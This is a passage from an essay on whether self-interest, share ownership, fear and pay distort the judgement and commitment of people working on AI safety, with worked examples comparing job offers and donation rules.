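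Someone who disregards future people is not necessarily selfish. She may care about the eight billion people alive today, nearly all of them strangers, and believe that nobody is wronged by never being born. That belief may be mistaken, but if it is true, she harms no one by holding it. She is easier to criticise if her choices leave later generations with a ruined planet or a permanent dictatorship, because those people will exist and will suffer.

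Caring about future people can also be partly self-interested. In a later book, Scheffler asked readers to imagine living a normal life but knowing that the Earth would be destroyed 30 days after their death. He thought that many things they value would then seem pointless. A scientist might see little reason to start a cancer project that nobody would live to finish. If Scheffler is right, even people who care mainly about their own lives have a reason to want humanity to outlast them.

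### Human beings and everyone else

Singer argued in 1981 that restricting equal consideration to our own species is as arbitrary as restricting it to our own race. Stopping AI from killing everyone is consistent with this view, because eight billion individuals would otherwise die, whatever their species. A reader of Leech's post added that other species may eventually need us. In 500 million to a billion years, a brighter sun will make the Earth too hot for most plants and animals unless someone shades it.

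Human interests can conflict with those of animals, or of AI systems if they can suffer. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later argued for faster AI for the sake of people alive today, argued that teaching AI to do what people want would mostly serve the consumption of whoever was alive at the time. He pointed to a breakdown of American household spending in which gifts and charity made up 3.1%. He thought aligned AI would make people far richer, but that people today are already far richer than their ancestors and still spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends.

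Barnett did not expect companies to solve this by building benevolent AI, because customers would rather buy a system that worked for them. He thought an AI that obeyed the law and ordinary moral norms would not solve it either, since those norms let people eat meat despite the harm to animals. He feared that people would use AI systems that could suffer if those systems were cheaper to train or did better work. He concluded that solving alignment might do more harm than good, though he accepted that AI with goals of its own could be even worse.

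One commenter expected people's selfish desires to be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was rich, leaving most resources for moral projects. Barnett replied that growing wealth has not obviously made people more generous so far. But even if households still gave away only 3.1%, becoming a hundred times richer would let them give about three times their current total spending, though their harmful spending could also grow a hundredfold.

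The same commenter worried less about selfishness than about humanity making philosophical or strategic mistakes. Another said the main concern had always been that AI would dominate humans as humans dominate animals. A third suggested people might choose AI that restrained them, just as someone might pay for a system that tricked her into exercising.

Barnett's prediction is plausible, but he uses "selfish" too broadly. Because he contrasts it with charity, it covers a father paying for his daughter's dentist as well as buying himself a sports car. Broad would call paying for the dentist altruism, though of a limited kind. Barnett's argument also doesn't show that AI safety researchers are selfish, since they may want humanity to survive partly so that it has time to treat animals better. But it gives them a reason to ask whether AI systems can suffer, and not to assume that whatever is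 good for humans is good for everyone.

### When partiality is selfish

Selfishness means giving too much weight to one's own interests, so putting a child first isn't selfish, even when it is wrong. If the engineer used her position to get her child a scarce treatment that another child needed more, she would be unfair to the other family, but she might gain nothing herself. The father who rushes a dangerous launch for his daughter is reckless with other people's lives, but he might willingly die to save her.

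A person who works only for people alive today may be short-sighted, and one who works only for humans may be guilty of what Singer calls speciesism. Neither is selfish merely for belonging to the group they help. But favouring one's species can overlap with selfishness. If animals' interests matter, someone who causes them great suffering for his own small pleasure is selfish in the ordinary sense, even if everyone he knows does the same.

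People can also claim to act for a group when they are acting for themselves. Suppose an 80-year-old campaigns for an early AI launch on behalf of everyone now alive. Then a new drug gives him another 40 healthy years, and he starts campaigning for delay. The drug works for hardly anyone else and the arguments about the risk have not changed, so his friends could reasonably suspect that he had been speaking mostly for himself.

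## Do self-interested motives harm judgement or commitment?

The 80-year-old who campaigned for an early launch before his new drug arrived may have been giving good advice, whatever his motives. But anyone who relied on him would want to know whether self-interest had distorted his reasoning, and whether he would still be an ally once his interests changed. People who hire or fund the engineer can ask the same about her. Even if her mixed motives are not wrong in themselves, they might lead her to choose the wrong work or to leave when the work stops suiting her.

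### Suspicious convergence

Suppose the engineer says that her new job does more good than any other job open to her. It is also the one she enjoys most. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis explains why such claims deserve a second look. He imagines Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. This should surprise Eleanor, because the best thing for one purpose is usually not the best for another.

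If enjoyment and usefulness were unrelated, the engineer's favourite among 20 jobs would have a 1-in-20 chance of being the most useful. They are probably somewhat related, since people tend to work better at things they like. Lewis gives two reasons why the top choices would still usually differ. First, people who aim for the very best on one measure often sacrifice the other. Fast runners tend to be good throwers in the general population, but elite athletes train for one or the other. Second, the engineer has only one favourite job but many she would like nearly as much, and by chance one of those will probably be more useful.

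The coincidence is less surprising when she has few options. If her scores for enjoyment and usefulness follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, and she has two job offers, the chance that the same one wins on both is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

With a correlation of 0.5, this is two in three. With 20 offers it would be much lower.

A coincidence of this kind is evidence of bias, but it doesn't prove that the claim is false. Suppose a friend thinks there is a 15% chance that the engineer's favourite job is the most useful one, and a 30% chance that she is biased. If she is biased, she would call it the most useful nine times out of ten, whether or not it was. If she is unbiased, she can tell whether it is. Once she says that her favourite is the most useful, the friend should raise the chance that she is biased from 30% to 72%, and the chance that she is right from 15% to 39%.

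Lewis likewise warns that Oliver could be biased and still be right. Rejecting his arguments just because he loves opera would be a fallacy, but Eleanor can reasonably give them less weight because he probably noticed the evidence for his own side first. Lewis also thinks that more modest claims are much less suspicious. For example, nobody should be surprised if the engineer says that her job is among the more useful ones and that she chose it from those because she liked it.

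Some overlap between what self-interest and altruism recommend should be expected. A post on the *convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* argues similarly that the best options for people who care mostly about the far future might well coincide with the best options for people who don't. The engineer's wish to survive is an even clearer case. If two projects both aim to stop AI from killing everyone, the one that better protects eight billion people also better protects her. Her fear might lead her to rank work on AI above work on malaria, but it gives her no reason to prefer a worse way of preventing extinction. Her salary and her taste for hard puzzles have no such connection with what works.

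Insiders can reply that they favour their own field because they understand it. Lewis suggests ways to check this. If they really know more, they should be good at predicting where informed opinion will move. It also matters whether people who learn more about the subject tend to join them or leave, and whether people who heard the rival arguments first reach the same conclusion. He also recommends that people watch for big changes in their own beliefs that don't change their plans. The engineer passes that test because she left her old job. A programmer who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone, and then finds a new reason why his present job is the best response, should be more worried. Lewis himself isn't confident that his decision to stay in medicine "really tracks the merits".

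### What the shares are worth

Suspicious convergence matters most when it involves money, because some AI companies now make their staff very rich. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from people who had worked there for at least two years. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, each could sell up to 20% of their holdings, for at most $2 million, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

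NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold a combined $232 billion, or about $44 million each. The typical employee has less than that average. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million and that slightly over half hold more than $10 million. Joining early made a large difference. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports that someone awarded options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million on average once it vests and is theirs to keep. Staff software engineers also earn salaries of $350,000 to $850,000, before any shares, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

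These figures cover all employees, not just safety researchers. Much of the wealth is also still on paper. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most have to schedule each sale well in advance. So for now, they have a large stake in the future share price.

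A safety researcher with $10 million in shares might have to advise on whether a new model needs two more months of testing. If the delay would lower the share price by 1%, it would cost her $100,000. If she values her life at the usual $10 million, the added safety from averting one microdoom is worth about $10 to her. The delay would then have to avert 10,000 microdooms, or one percentage point of risk, before it was in her own interest. If her wealth led her to value her life at $50 million, it would still have to avert 2,000. Both motives are self-interested, but her wish to stay alive would do little to offset her financial incentive to oppose the delay.

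Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company could cloud decisions like this one. Anthropic has some protection. As a public benefit corporation, its board must balance profit against a social mission, and a separate trust can appoint four of its seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Widespread share ownership could then bias the company's decisions as well as individual researchers' advice.

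Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself reportedly worried about the effect of so much money. According to The Free Press Journal, the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for the sake of safety and its stock fell to zero. This is a good question, but candidates who want the shares can easily guess the answer the company wants.

### Giving the money away

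Many of these employees plan to give away part of their wealth. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Mint reports that employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, with a one-for-one match. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. OpenAI was slower to let employees donate equity, and Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes frustration among staff who had been waiting.

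A pledge reduces an employee's own stake in the share price, but it gives her charities a stake in it. The table shows how much each party would lose if the price fell by 1%, for an employee with $10 million in vested shares.

| What she has pledged | Her own loss | Her charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $0 |
| A quarter, matched one for one | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Half, matched three for one | $50,000 | $200,000 |

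The most generous employee has the least to lose personally, but her charities have a great deal to lose until they sell the shares. At $5,000 a life, $200,000 would save 40 people, so she has an unselfish reason to want the price to stay high. She should still favour the two-month delay if it averts even a two-hundredth of a microdoom, which would also save 40 of the people now alive on average. But because she can check the share price every morning and can't observe such a small change in risk, a pure altruist like her could give the price too much weight as easily as a selfish person could.

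The donations may also affect the judgement of the people who receive them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that some of the money will probably go to nonprofits that check the safety claims of AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to such groups. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Several other groups have no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. A forum commenter quoted in the article expected that donors from the industry would be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them", and so would neglect groups that want AI development to stop.

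The same article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. According to KSL, they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. As the table suggests, the move removes one reason for bias but may leave another.

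### Pledges, a resignation and a letter

People's choices can reveal more about their motives than their explanations do, especially when the choices are expensive. But the founders' pledge reveals less than its size suggests, because each founder would keep about $4 billion and wouldn't have to give up anything they could plausibly want. David Callahan, who edits a publication on philanthropy, told Transformer that he expected them to keep their word, "Because what else are you going to do with all the money?" He also said that very rich people often give modestly or put it off, so a founder who does give 80% will have done something unusual. Most of the money hasn't been donated yet, and KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

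Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and that nobody's shares vested before six. If he had waited, his first shares would have vested at about the time the company went public. Mills notes that other researchers had resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably keeping their shares.

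The resignation is strong evidence that Coxon believes what he says about the danger, but weaker evidence of altruism. A person who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030 has less use for money that will arrive over several years, so even a selfish person with that belief might give it up. Leaving can also bring a clear conscience and public attention, and his announcement drew more than 115 million views. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but they are unlikely to have been his reason for resigning, because he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly too.

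A sacrifice doesn't make someone's judgement correct either. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* says he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires much of its general ability. He was not a safety researcher, so by leaving he stopped contributing to something he thought dangerous. A colleague who tests for danger faces a different choice.

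*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. An employee who says this in public is probably not trying to raise the share price, so working for an AI company doesn't always make people play down the danger. Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, though they seem to have agreed about the risk. A person who stays may think he can do more good from the inside, or may not want to give up his pay, and outsiders can't tell which from his decision to stay.

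It is harder to infer anyone's motives from the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed it to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Signing required little sacrifice. Amodei was one of the signatories, and Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the letter. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now. A selfish employee could sign for the same reason that a free rider might vote for a tax, because the restraint would apply to competitors as well. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

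The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Google's Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because a plan would be better than panic. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the letter as proof that many employees are "terrified", but also praised its organisers for wording it so that people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. We therefore can't infer from a signature on such a letter how frightened the signer is.

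### Fear

People at AI companies have a financial reason to think the danger is small, while fear may make the danger seem larger or make it harder to think clearly. Readers argued about this in 2022, when the pseudonymous young man in the UK published his estimate of his own chances of dying from AI. One felt queasy about telling people in detail that they might die, even if it was true, and expected it to make them less playful and imaginative. This reader also expected them to make worse decisions about research and careers than they would by asking how a comfortable person could do the most good.

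The writer had the opposite intuition, that feeling the danger would help people take AI safety as seriously as more immediate problems. Another reader said the post had this effect on them. They had known about the risk for some time, but had thought of it as something that would happen to "humanity" and not to them.

The queasy reader could see the writer's point, and expected to work harder and care less about a pleasant life if they were a wartime general or a Manhattan Project scientist. But the reader suggested that the effect of fear may depend on the work. A vivid sense of danger may help soldiers, who know what they have to do and need determination. Philosophers work on problems that nobody has defined properly, and fear may stop them from trying odd ideas. A general who keeps thinking about his own death will probably make mistakes. The reader thought the problems of AI safety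 were still too poorly understood for people to behave like generals.

That was a reasonable description of much of the field in 2022. The engineer now tests systems for known kinds of dangerous behaviour, which is closer to the soldier's job. Fear might help her run one more test before a release, but it might also make her worse at noticing that she is testing for the wrong thing.

One reader also worried that some young effective altruists were in more danger from suicide or risky activities than from AI, and suspected a link between poor mental health and a preoccupation with extinction. The reader called this only an intuition. The writer shared the concern, which had been his main reason for hesitating to publish, and pointed out that a 3.7% risk over 30 years was fairly low. Nobody in the discussion had survey evidence about distress among AI safety workers. The queasy reader suggested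 asking scientists who study cancer, heart disease or ageing whether it motivates or depresses them that their own failures might one day contribute to their deaths.

Research on public campaigns offers some indirect evidence. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with about 27,000 people in all, and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, a fairly small effect. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do about the danger, and when they recommended a single act instead of a repeated one. This suggests that fear is more likely to get someone to apply for a job in AI safety than to keep her working well for ten years. The studies measured persuasion, so they provide little evidence on whether frightened people reason worse.

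### Volunteers and cadets

Psychologists have studied how motives affect commitment in other demanding work. In 1995 Allen Omoto and Mark Snyder published a study of 116 volunteers at an organisation that helped people with AIDS. A questionnaire measured their motives for volunteering. Some motives were about other people, such as humanitarian values and concern for the communities most affected by the disease. Others were about the volunteers themselves, such as wanting to learn about AIDS, grow as people or feel better about themselves. Omoto and Snyder then found out how long each person kept volunteering, over about two and a half years.

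Volunteers with stronger self-oriented motives stayed longer. Those with generally helpful personalities tended to be more satisfied but did not stay longer. One explanation is that the work was often distressing, and people who also benefited from it had a reason to continue when compassion was not enough.

The study had a sample of only 116, which gives a correlation a margin of error of nearly 0.2 in either direction, so the benefit could be much larger or smaller than it appeared. Louis Penner and Marcia Finkelstein did not find the same pattern in their 1998 study of AIDS volunteers. The evidence that self-interest helps people persevere is therefore suggestive at best, though it counts against the assumption that only selfless people last.

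Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2014. They used surveys in which more than 10,000 new cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had rated their reasons for coming. Some reasons were internal to the work, such as wanting to lead soldiers, and others were instrumental, such as wanting a better job later. They then tracked who became an officer, who stayed in the army beyond the compulsory period, usually five years, and who was chosen for early promotion.

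Cadets with stronger internal motives did better on all three measures. But internal motives helped less when a cadet also had strong instrumental ones. A simple version of the relationship is:

benefit of one more point of internal motive = *b* − *d* × instrumental motive

Here *b* is the benefit for someone with no instrumental motive, and *d* is how much each point of instrumental motive reduces that benefit. If, for illustration, *b* were 10 percentage points and *d* were 2, another point of internal motive would raise the chance of staying by 8 percentage points for a cadet who scores 1 on instrumental motives, but by only 2 for one who scores 4. In a sample this large, even a correlation of 0.02 can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the effect matters much in practice.

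Both studies could be right, because they covered different kinds of self-interest. A volunteer who wants to learn and grow gets those benefits only by continuing to volunteer. A cadet who wants a good civilian job has most of what he came for when he graduates, and can get the rest by leaving the army. The research questions also differed: Omoto and Snyder asked whether self-oriented motives were associated with longer service, while Wrzesniewski and colleagues asked whether instrumental motives weakened the effect of internal ones.

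The engineer's interest in technical puzzles resembles the volunteers' wish to learn, since it will last as long as the puzzles do. Her fear will probably last as long as she thinks the danger is real and her work helps. Shares in an AI company are more like the cadets' civilian jobs. They give her a strong reason to stay until they vest and she can sell them, but very little reason afterwards. If she joined mainly for the shares, her colleagues should expect her to leave around then. If she joined for several reasons, the cadet study suggests that the money may have weakened her other motives. However, the study compared people whose motives already differed and didn't give anyone a new motive.

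The studies of volunteers at an AIDS charity and cadets at a military academy are only analogies for AI safety. The volunteers were unpaid, the cadets had signed up for years of compulsory service, and neither study measured the desire to save one's own life. Direct evidence about AI safety workers is thin and consists mostly of individual cases like Coxon's and people's impressions of their colleagues.

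### Recruiting people with self-interest

A group that wants more people to work on AI safety has to decide whether to tell them that the work could save their own lives. An experiment on car tyres suggests that appeals to self-interest can fail even when they are true. Properly inflated tyres save fuel, which saves drivers money and helps the environment. In a study published in 2013, Jan Willem Bolderdijk and colleagues offered drivers at a petrol station a free tyre check. Some drivers saw a financial appeal, some an environmental appeal, and others a neutral message. Significantly fewer accepted after the financial appeal than after either of the other messages.

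The researchers' explanation is that people like to think well of themselves and would rather see themselves as green than greedy. In two related studies, participants expected to feel better about checking their tyres to help the environment than to save money.

A driver saves only a little by inflating her tyres, so she can turn the money down for the sake of her self-image. Few people would turn down a $500,000 salary for that reason. Wanting to survive also doesn't seem greedy, and a parent may be proud to act for a child. The experiment is a better guide to small requests, such as signing a petition or coming to a talk, than to a change of career. It also measured only how many people said yes. A recruiter in AI safety should care more about who says yes, because an appeal to pay and prestige could attract many applicants and still lower the share who would speak up for a safe decision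 that was bad for the company.

An AI safety training programme could test this directly by randomly varying whether each invitation stresses the danger to the reader's family, the danger to everyone or the career prospects. It could then record who applies, how well they do and who is still in the field five years later.

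## How can one person weigh both kinds of reason?

The engineer is choosing between a job that is better for her and one that is better for strangers. She cares about both her own interests and theirs, and she could combine them in at least four ways. She could give each a weight and add them up. She could secure enough for herself and her family, then choose impartially. She could keep separate budgets for separate aims. Or she could do whatever helps others most and consider her own interests only to break ties.

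### Weights and floors

To use a weighted sum, the engineer has to know how much weight she gives a stranger relative to herself. If she would pay $62.50 to save a stranger's life but not $5,000, and values her own life at the usual $10 million, she gives a stranger between 1/160,000 and 1/2,000 of the weight she gives herself.

She may find that embarrassing and decide that a stranger should count for a thousandth as much as she does. A stranger's life is then worth $10,000 to her, so it is worth giving $5,000 to save one, and another $5,000 to save the next. She should keep giving until a dollar matters to her twice as much as it did at the start. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she has to spend, as economists often assume, that happens when she has given away half of what she had to spend.

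The main difficulty with weights is that people don't foresee what they imply. Few people who value a stranger a thousandth as much as themselves expect to owe half their money as a result. Hardly anyone can choose a weight in advance and live by it, and a person who dislikes the answer can always adjust the weight.

Most people who weigh both kinds of reason do it without numbers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose estimate of AI risk appeared earlier, explains why he took a job helping to design Claude's character. When a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting shares, he replied that he cared about "both altruistic and non-altruistic values". He mentioned donations, but also security, freedom, helping his family and perhaps raising children. His answer is unusually frank, but others can't use it to check whether he struck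 the right balance.

One person can give weight to both kinds of reason by reserving a fixed amount for themselves, which makes the balance easier to check. *The Further Pledge*, from Giving What We Can, describes a commitment to choose an annual living allowance and give away everything earned above it until retirement. In its example, someone allows herself $20,000 a year, plus $5,000 to support children or elderly relatives. She needs to earn about $30,000 before tax to cover this, and gives away the rest. The allowance rises with inflation but not with her salary. The philosopher Toby Ord started with an allowance of £20,000 and cut it to £18,000 a year later.

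Very few people want to live like this. Giving What We Can lists 50 people who have taken the Further Pledge and 10,737 who have pledged to give 10% of their income. The rule also treats the engineer's interests oddly, because it puts her smallest comfort ahead of the needs of any number of strangers until she reaches the floor, and then gives her comfort no weight. She also sets the floor herself, and might raise it after a few years of good pay.

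### Budgets and ties

Yudkowsky describes what he called a "selfish good deed". While out walking, he noticed a parked car with its boot wide open, so he rang the doorbell and told the owner. He already worked for a non-profit, and doubted that this was the most useful way to spend a minute. But helping restored his willpower, and he feared that he would become less altruistic if he walked past people's problems.

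In *Purchase fuzzies and utilons separately*, Yudkowsky (2009) recommends buying warm feelings, status and results one at a time, because a gift meant to provide all three will provide none of them efficiently. He advises a new billionaire who wants a warm feeling to give $10,000 anonymously to a woman who is about to drop out of college for lack of money. To impress friends, the billionaire should give $100,000 to a fashionable science prize and brag about it. The billionaire should then calculate coldly where the rest of the charity money will do the most good. Yudkowsky thinks the billionaire should spend at least 20 times as much on results as on warm feelings.

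Julia Wise, a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement, describes keeping two budgets in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*. If she gives to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, the money comes from the same budget as coffee with friends, and she doesn't have to justify it as the best way to improve the world. The other budget is for giving as effectively as she can. Wise later worried that people who give very little might take this as permission to keep doing so, and added that she wants significant resources to go to improving the world.

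When a reader asked how large each budget should be, Wise suggested thinking about other people's situations for a while, letting that inform the amount, and then not thinking about it every day, because guilt can't keep anyone going forever. She sets her donations once a year. After that, she weighs a holiday only against other things that would make her own life better. Another reader doubted that this could last, because a goal like preventing suffering has no natural limit and will keep drawing time and money away from other goals.

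Another problem is that a budget can help a couple divide their income, but not decide whether a more useful job is worth losing most of it. Wise and her husband, Jeff Kaufman, try to give half their income. Kaufman reports in *Donations* that they earned $782,000 in 2021 and gave $400,000. In June 2022 he announced that he was leaving Google for a project that tries to detect pandemics early. In 2023 the couple earned $153,800 and gave $74,000. The share they gave hardly changed, but their annual donations fell by $326,000, and what they kept before tax fell from $382,000 to about $80,000.

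One of Wise's readers rejected separate budgets and came close to using self-interest only as a tie-breaker. This reader cared slightly more about some people than others, but usually not enough to act differently, and thought it was not okay to give to a local arts group when the money could do far more good elsewhere. The reader would still keep whatever is essential to a healthy personal life.

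Weighing every purchase against what the money could do for someone poorer can make people miserable. Wise used to ask herself in shops whether she needed an ice cream as much as a poor woman needed to vaccinate her child, which made buying groceries maddening. Her critic replied that a person can skip a mocha without anguish, and that the people who write about moral anxiety are mostly those who have it.

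The rule also depends on what counts as a tie. Two options almost never do exactly equal good, so if only exact ties count, people can almost never use self-interest to choose. If options tie whenever the difference is smaller than the uncertainty, nearly every choice in AI safety is a tie, and people can make almost all of them by self-interest.

### Three job offers

Suppose the engineer now has three offers. An AI company would pay her $540,000 a year to work on safety, half of it in shares. That is close to the $550,000 a commenter on Carlsmith's post reported for Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers. A non-profit that tests AI systems would pay $180,000. Her old employer would pay $300,000, and she could donate some of it. The AI company's hours are so long that she would accept $250,000 less from it to work the hours of either other job.

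She guesses that her work at the non-profit would avert 0.02 microdooms a year, which would save 160 lives on average. She thinks the company job would achieve half as much, because some of her work would help the company build more powerful systems sooner. The non-profit has enough money but can't find enough good people, so she would send any donations to a malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000. The example ignores tax.

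| Each year | AI company | Non-profit | Old employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $540,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| Worth to her, allowing for the hours | $290,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| Lives saved by the work | 80 | 160 | 0 |
| Lives saved if she also gives away all pay above $120,000 | 164 | 172 | 36 |

Her own survival hardly matters in this choice, because the non-profit job would give her extra safety worth about 20 cents a year, and the company job about 10 cents.

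If a stranger's life is worth $1,000 to her, the weighted sum is $370,000 for the company, $340,000 for the non-profit and $300,000 for her old employer. She would not donate, because saving a life costs five times what it is worth to her. With a floor of $120,000, the non-profit is the best option, saving eight more lives than the next best.

Separate budgets give a worse answer. If she treats her job as a personal matter and gives away 10% of her pay, she stays with her old employer. Compared with taking the company job, this leaves her the equivalent of $34,000 better off, but about 85 more people die. She could instead put her career in the altruistic budget and her salary in the personal one, in which case she would join the non-profit. 80,000 Hours' *How to balance impact and doing what you love* describes its author doing roughly this. He makes helping others the main goal of his career,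 gives up 10% of his income, and spends the rest on whatever makes him happiest.

If she treats 172 and 164 as a tie, the tie-breaker is which job is better for her. That is also the non-profit, because its hours are shorter and she would give away the other job's extra pay anyway.

| Rule | Job | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with a stranger's life worth $1,000 to her | AI company | She values a stranger's life at more than $1,375, or the company job saves fewer than 50 lives: non-profit |
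| Floor of $120,000 | Non-profit | She needs more than $180,000, or the charity can save a life for less than $4,500: AI company |
| Separate budgets, with the job as a personal matter | Old employer | She puts her career in the altruistic budget: non-profit |
| Tie-breaker only | Non-profit | Both safety jobs save a tenth as many lives: AI company |

In the last row, where safety work achieves little, the main benefit of the company job is its salary, which could pay for a lot of malaria nets. But the salary does not justify harmful work. If the company job caused 60 deaths a year and the non-profit job saved only 16 lives, she would do the most good by staying with her old employer and donating.

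Her choice also depends on whether the non-profit is short of people or money. If it could hire someone as good as she is for every $180,000 it received, her surplus pay from the AI company would fund more than two researchers. Their work and hers would together save about 450 lives a year, compared with about 210 if she took the non-profit job and gave it her surplus pay. She should ask the non-profit which it needs before she compares salaries. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that many organisations the group surveyed were short of people to manage staff, hire and run offices. The most useful vacancy may therefore be one of these jobs rather than the technical one she wants.

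The harm an AI company does is the hardest of these facts to establish. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* says that one more researcher, even one who resists the incentives, is unlikely to improve a company's odds much, and that all work at the leading companies is irresponsible. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says that some safety and security jobs at these companies may be among the most useful anywhere. It advises people to avoid most other jobs there, including marketing and building more powerful models, unless they feel very confident in the company's leaders. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway. A company presumably offers someone a job because it expects her to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the job is harmful.

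80,000 Hours also counts the knowledge and contacts people gain at these companies as an important benefit, especially early in a career, but the engineer would need time to use them. Todd said some forecasters with good records told him there was a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research in 2026. If they are right to worry, a job that is useful now is worth more to an altruist than one that prepares her for 2040.

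### Dividing $10,000

The engineer can use the same rules to divide a smaller sum. Suppose she has $10,000 to split between an AI safety group, the malaria charity and her savings. The full amount would save two lives at the malaria charity. For AI safety, she considers two estimates equally likely. If saving a life costs $100,000, her $10,000 would save 0.1 lives on average. If it costs $1,000, her money would save ten. The average of the two estimates is about five lives.

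If she values a stranger's life at $1,000, the AI safety gift is worth about $5,000 to her, so under a weighted sum she saves the whole $10,000 for herself. She would give the money away only if she valued a stranger's life at almost $2,000 or more. If she instead sets a floor for her emergency savings, and they are $4,000 below what her family needs, she adds $4,000 to them and gives the other $6,000 to AI safety.

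If she keeps separate budgets, she might save half and give half. If she follows Yudkowsky's ratio, at most $238 of the $5,000 she gives goes to something that makes her feel good, such as a neighbour's fundraiser, and the rest goes to AI safety. Someone who wants to be sure she has helped a person could spend the $238 on malaria nets.

An impartial donor gives all $10,000 to AI safety unless she needs some of it to keep working well. But she should give to fight malaria instead if she thinks the optimistic estimate has less than about a one-in-five chance of being right. If she treats five lives and two lives as a tie, she has to decide by self-interest. The AI safety gift would buy her less than a cent's worth of protection, so she would in effect choose whichever gift felt better.

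### Which motive is doing the work?

The engineer can look for the motive behind her choice by imagining different circumstances. She can suppose that she has no child and that a heart condition will kill her in ten years, five years before AI becomes dangerous. These details matter because she might stay for a child's sake, or leave to do other things if she had only three years to live. If she would still want the non-profit job in the imagined case, she doesn't need fear for herself to motivate her. Her concern for strangers may be enough, or she may just enjoy the puzzles. She can tell these motives apart by imagining that the work is dull.

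The influence of money is easier to test. She can ask herself whether she would still want to work at the AI company if it paid the same $180,000 as the non-profit. In the example, the company job saves half as many people and takes up her evenings, so she would have little reason to prefer it. If she tells her friends that she is joining the company because she can do more good there, the pay is probably influencing her more than she admits.

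She can also ask whether she would accept a conclusion that meant losing her job. Suppose an outside review finds that her group's tests catch nothing the companies miss. She will want to look for mistakes in it, and there may be some. But she should ask whether she would have read a favourable review as carefully. It helps to write down what result would convince her before she knows what the review will say.

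A person's choices reveal more about her motives when self-interest and altruism conflict. A colleague's project might do more good than hers but compete for the same grant, or an excellent applicant might be more useful to a rival group. If she recommends the project for the grant or the applicant to the rival group, she has acted for others and partly against her own interest. One such choice doesn't prove much, because generosity also helps her reputation, but a friend who has seen ten of them has better evidence of her motives than a thought experiment would provide.

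People can examine their own motives and still miss a bias. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares had hardly ever crossed their mind when they argued for measures that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, and thought that colleagues' opinions and a secure, prestigious job influenced them much more than the shares did. The employee may be right, but would say the same if the shares were biasing them without their knowledge.

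If the engineer finds that she wants the non-profit job mainly out of fear, she should check her estimate of 160 lives a year with someone who isn't afraid.

### Safeguards

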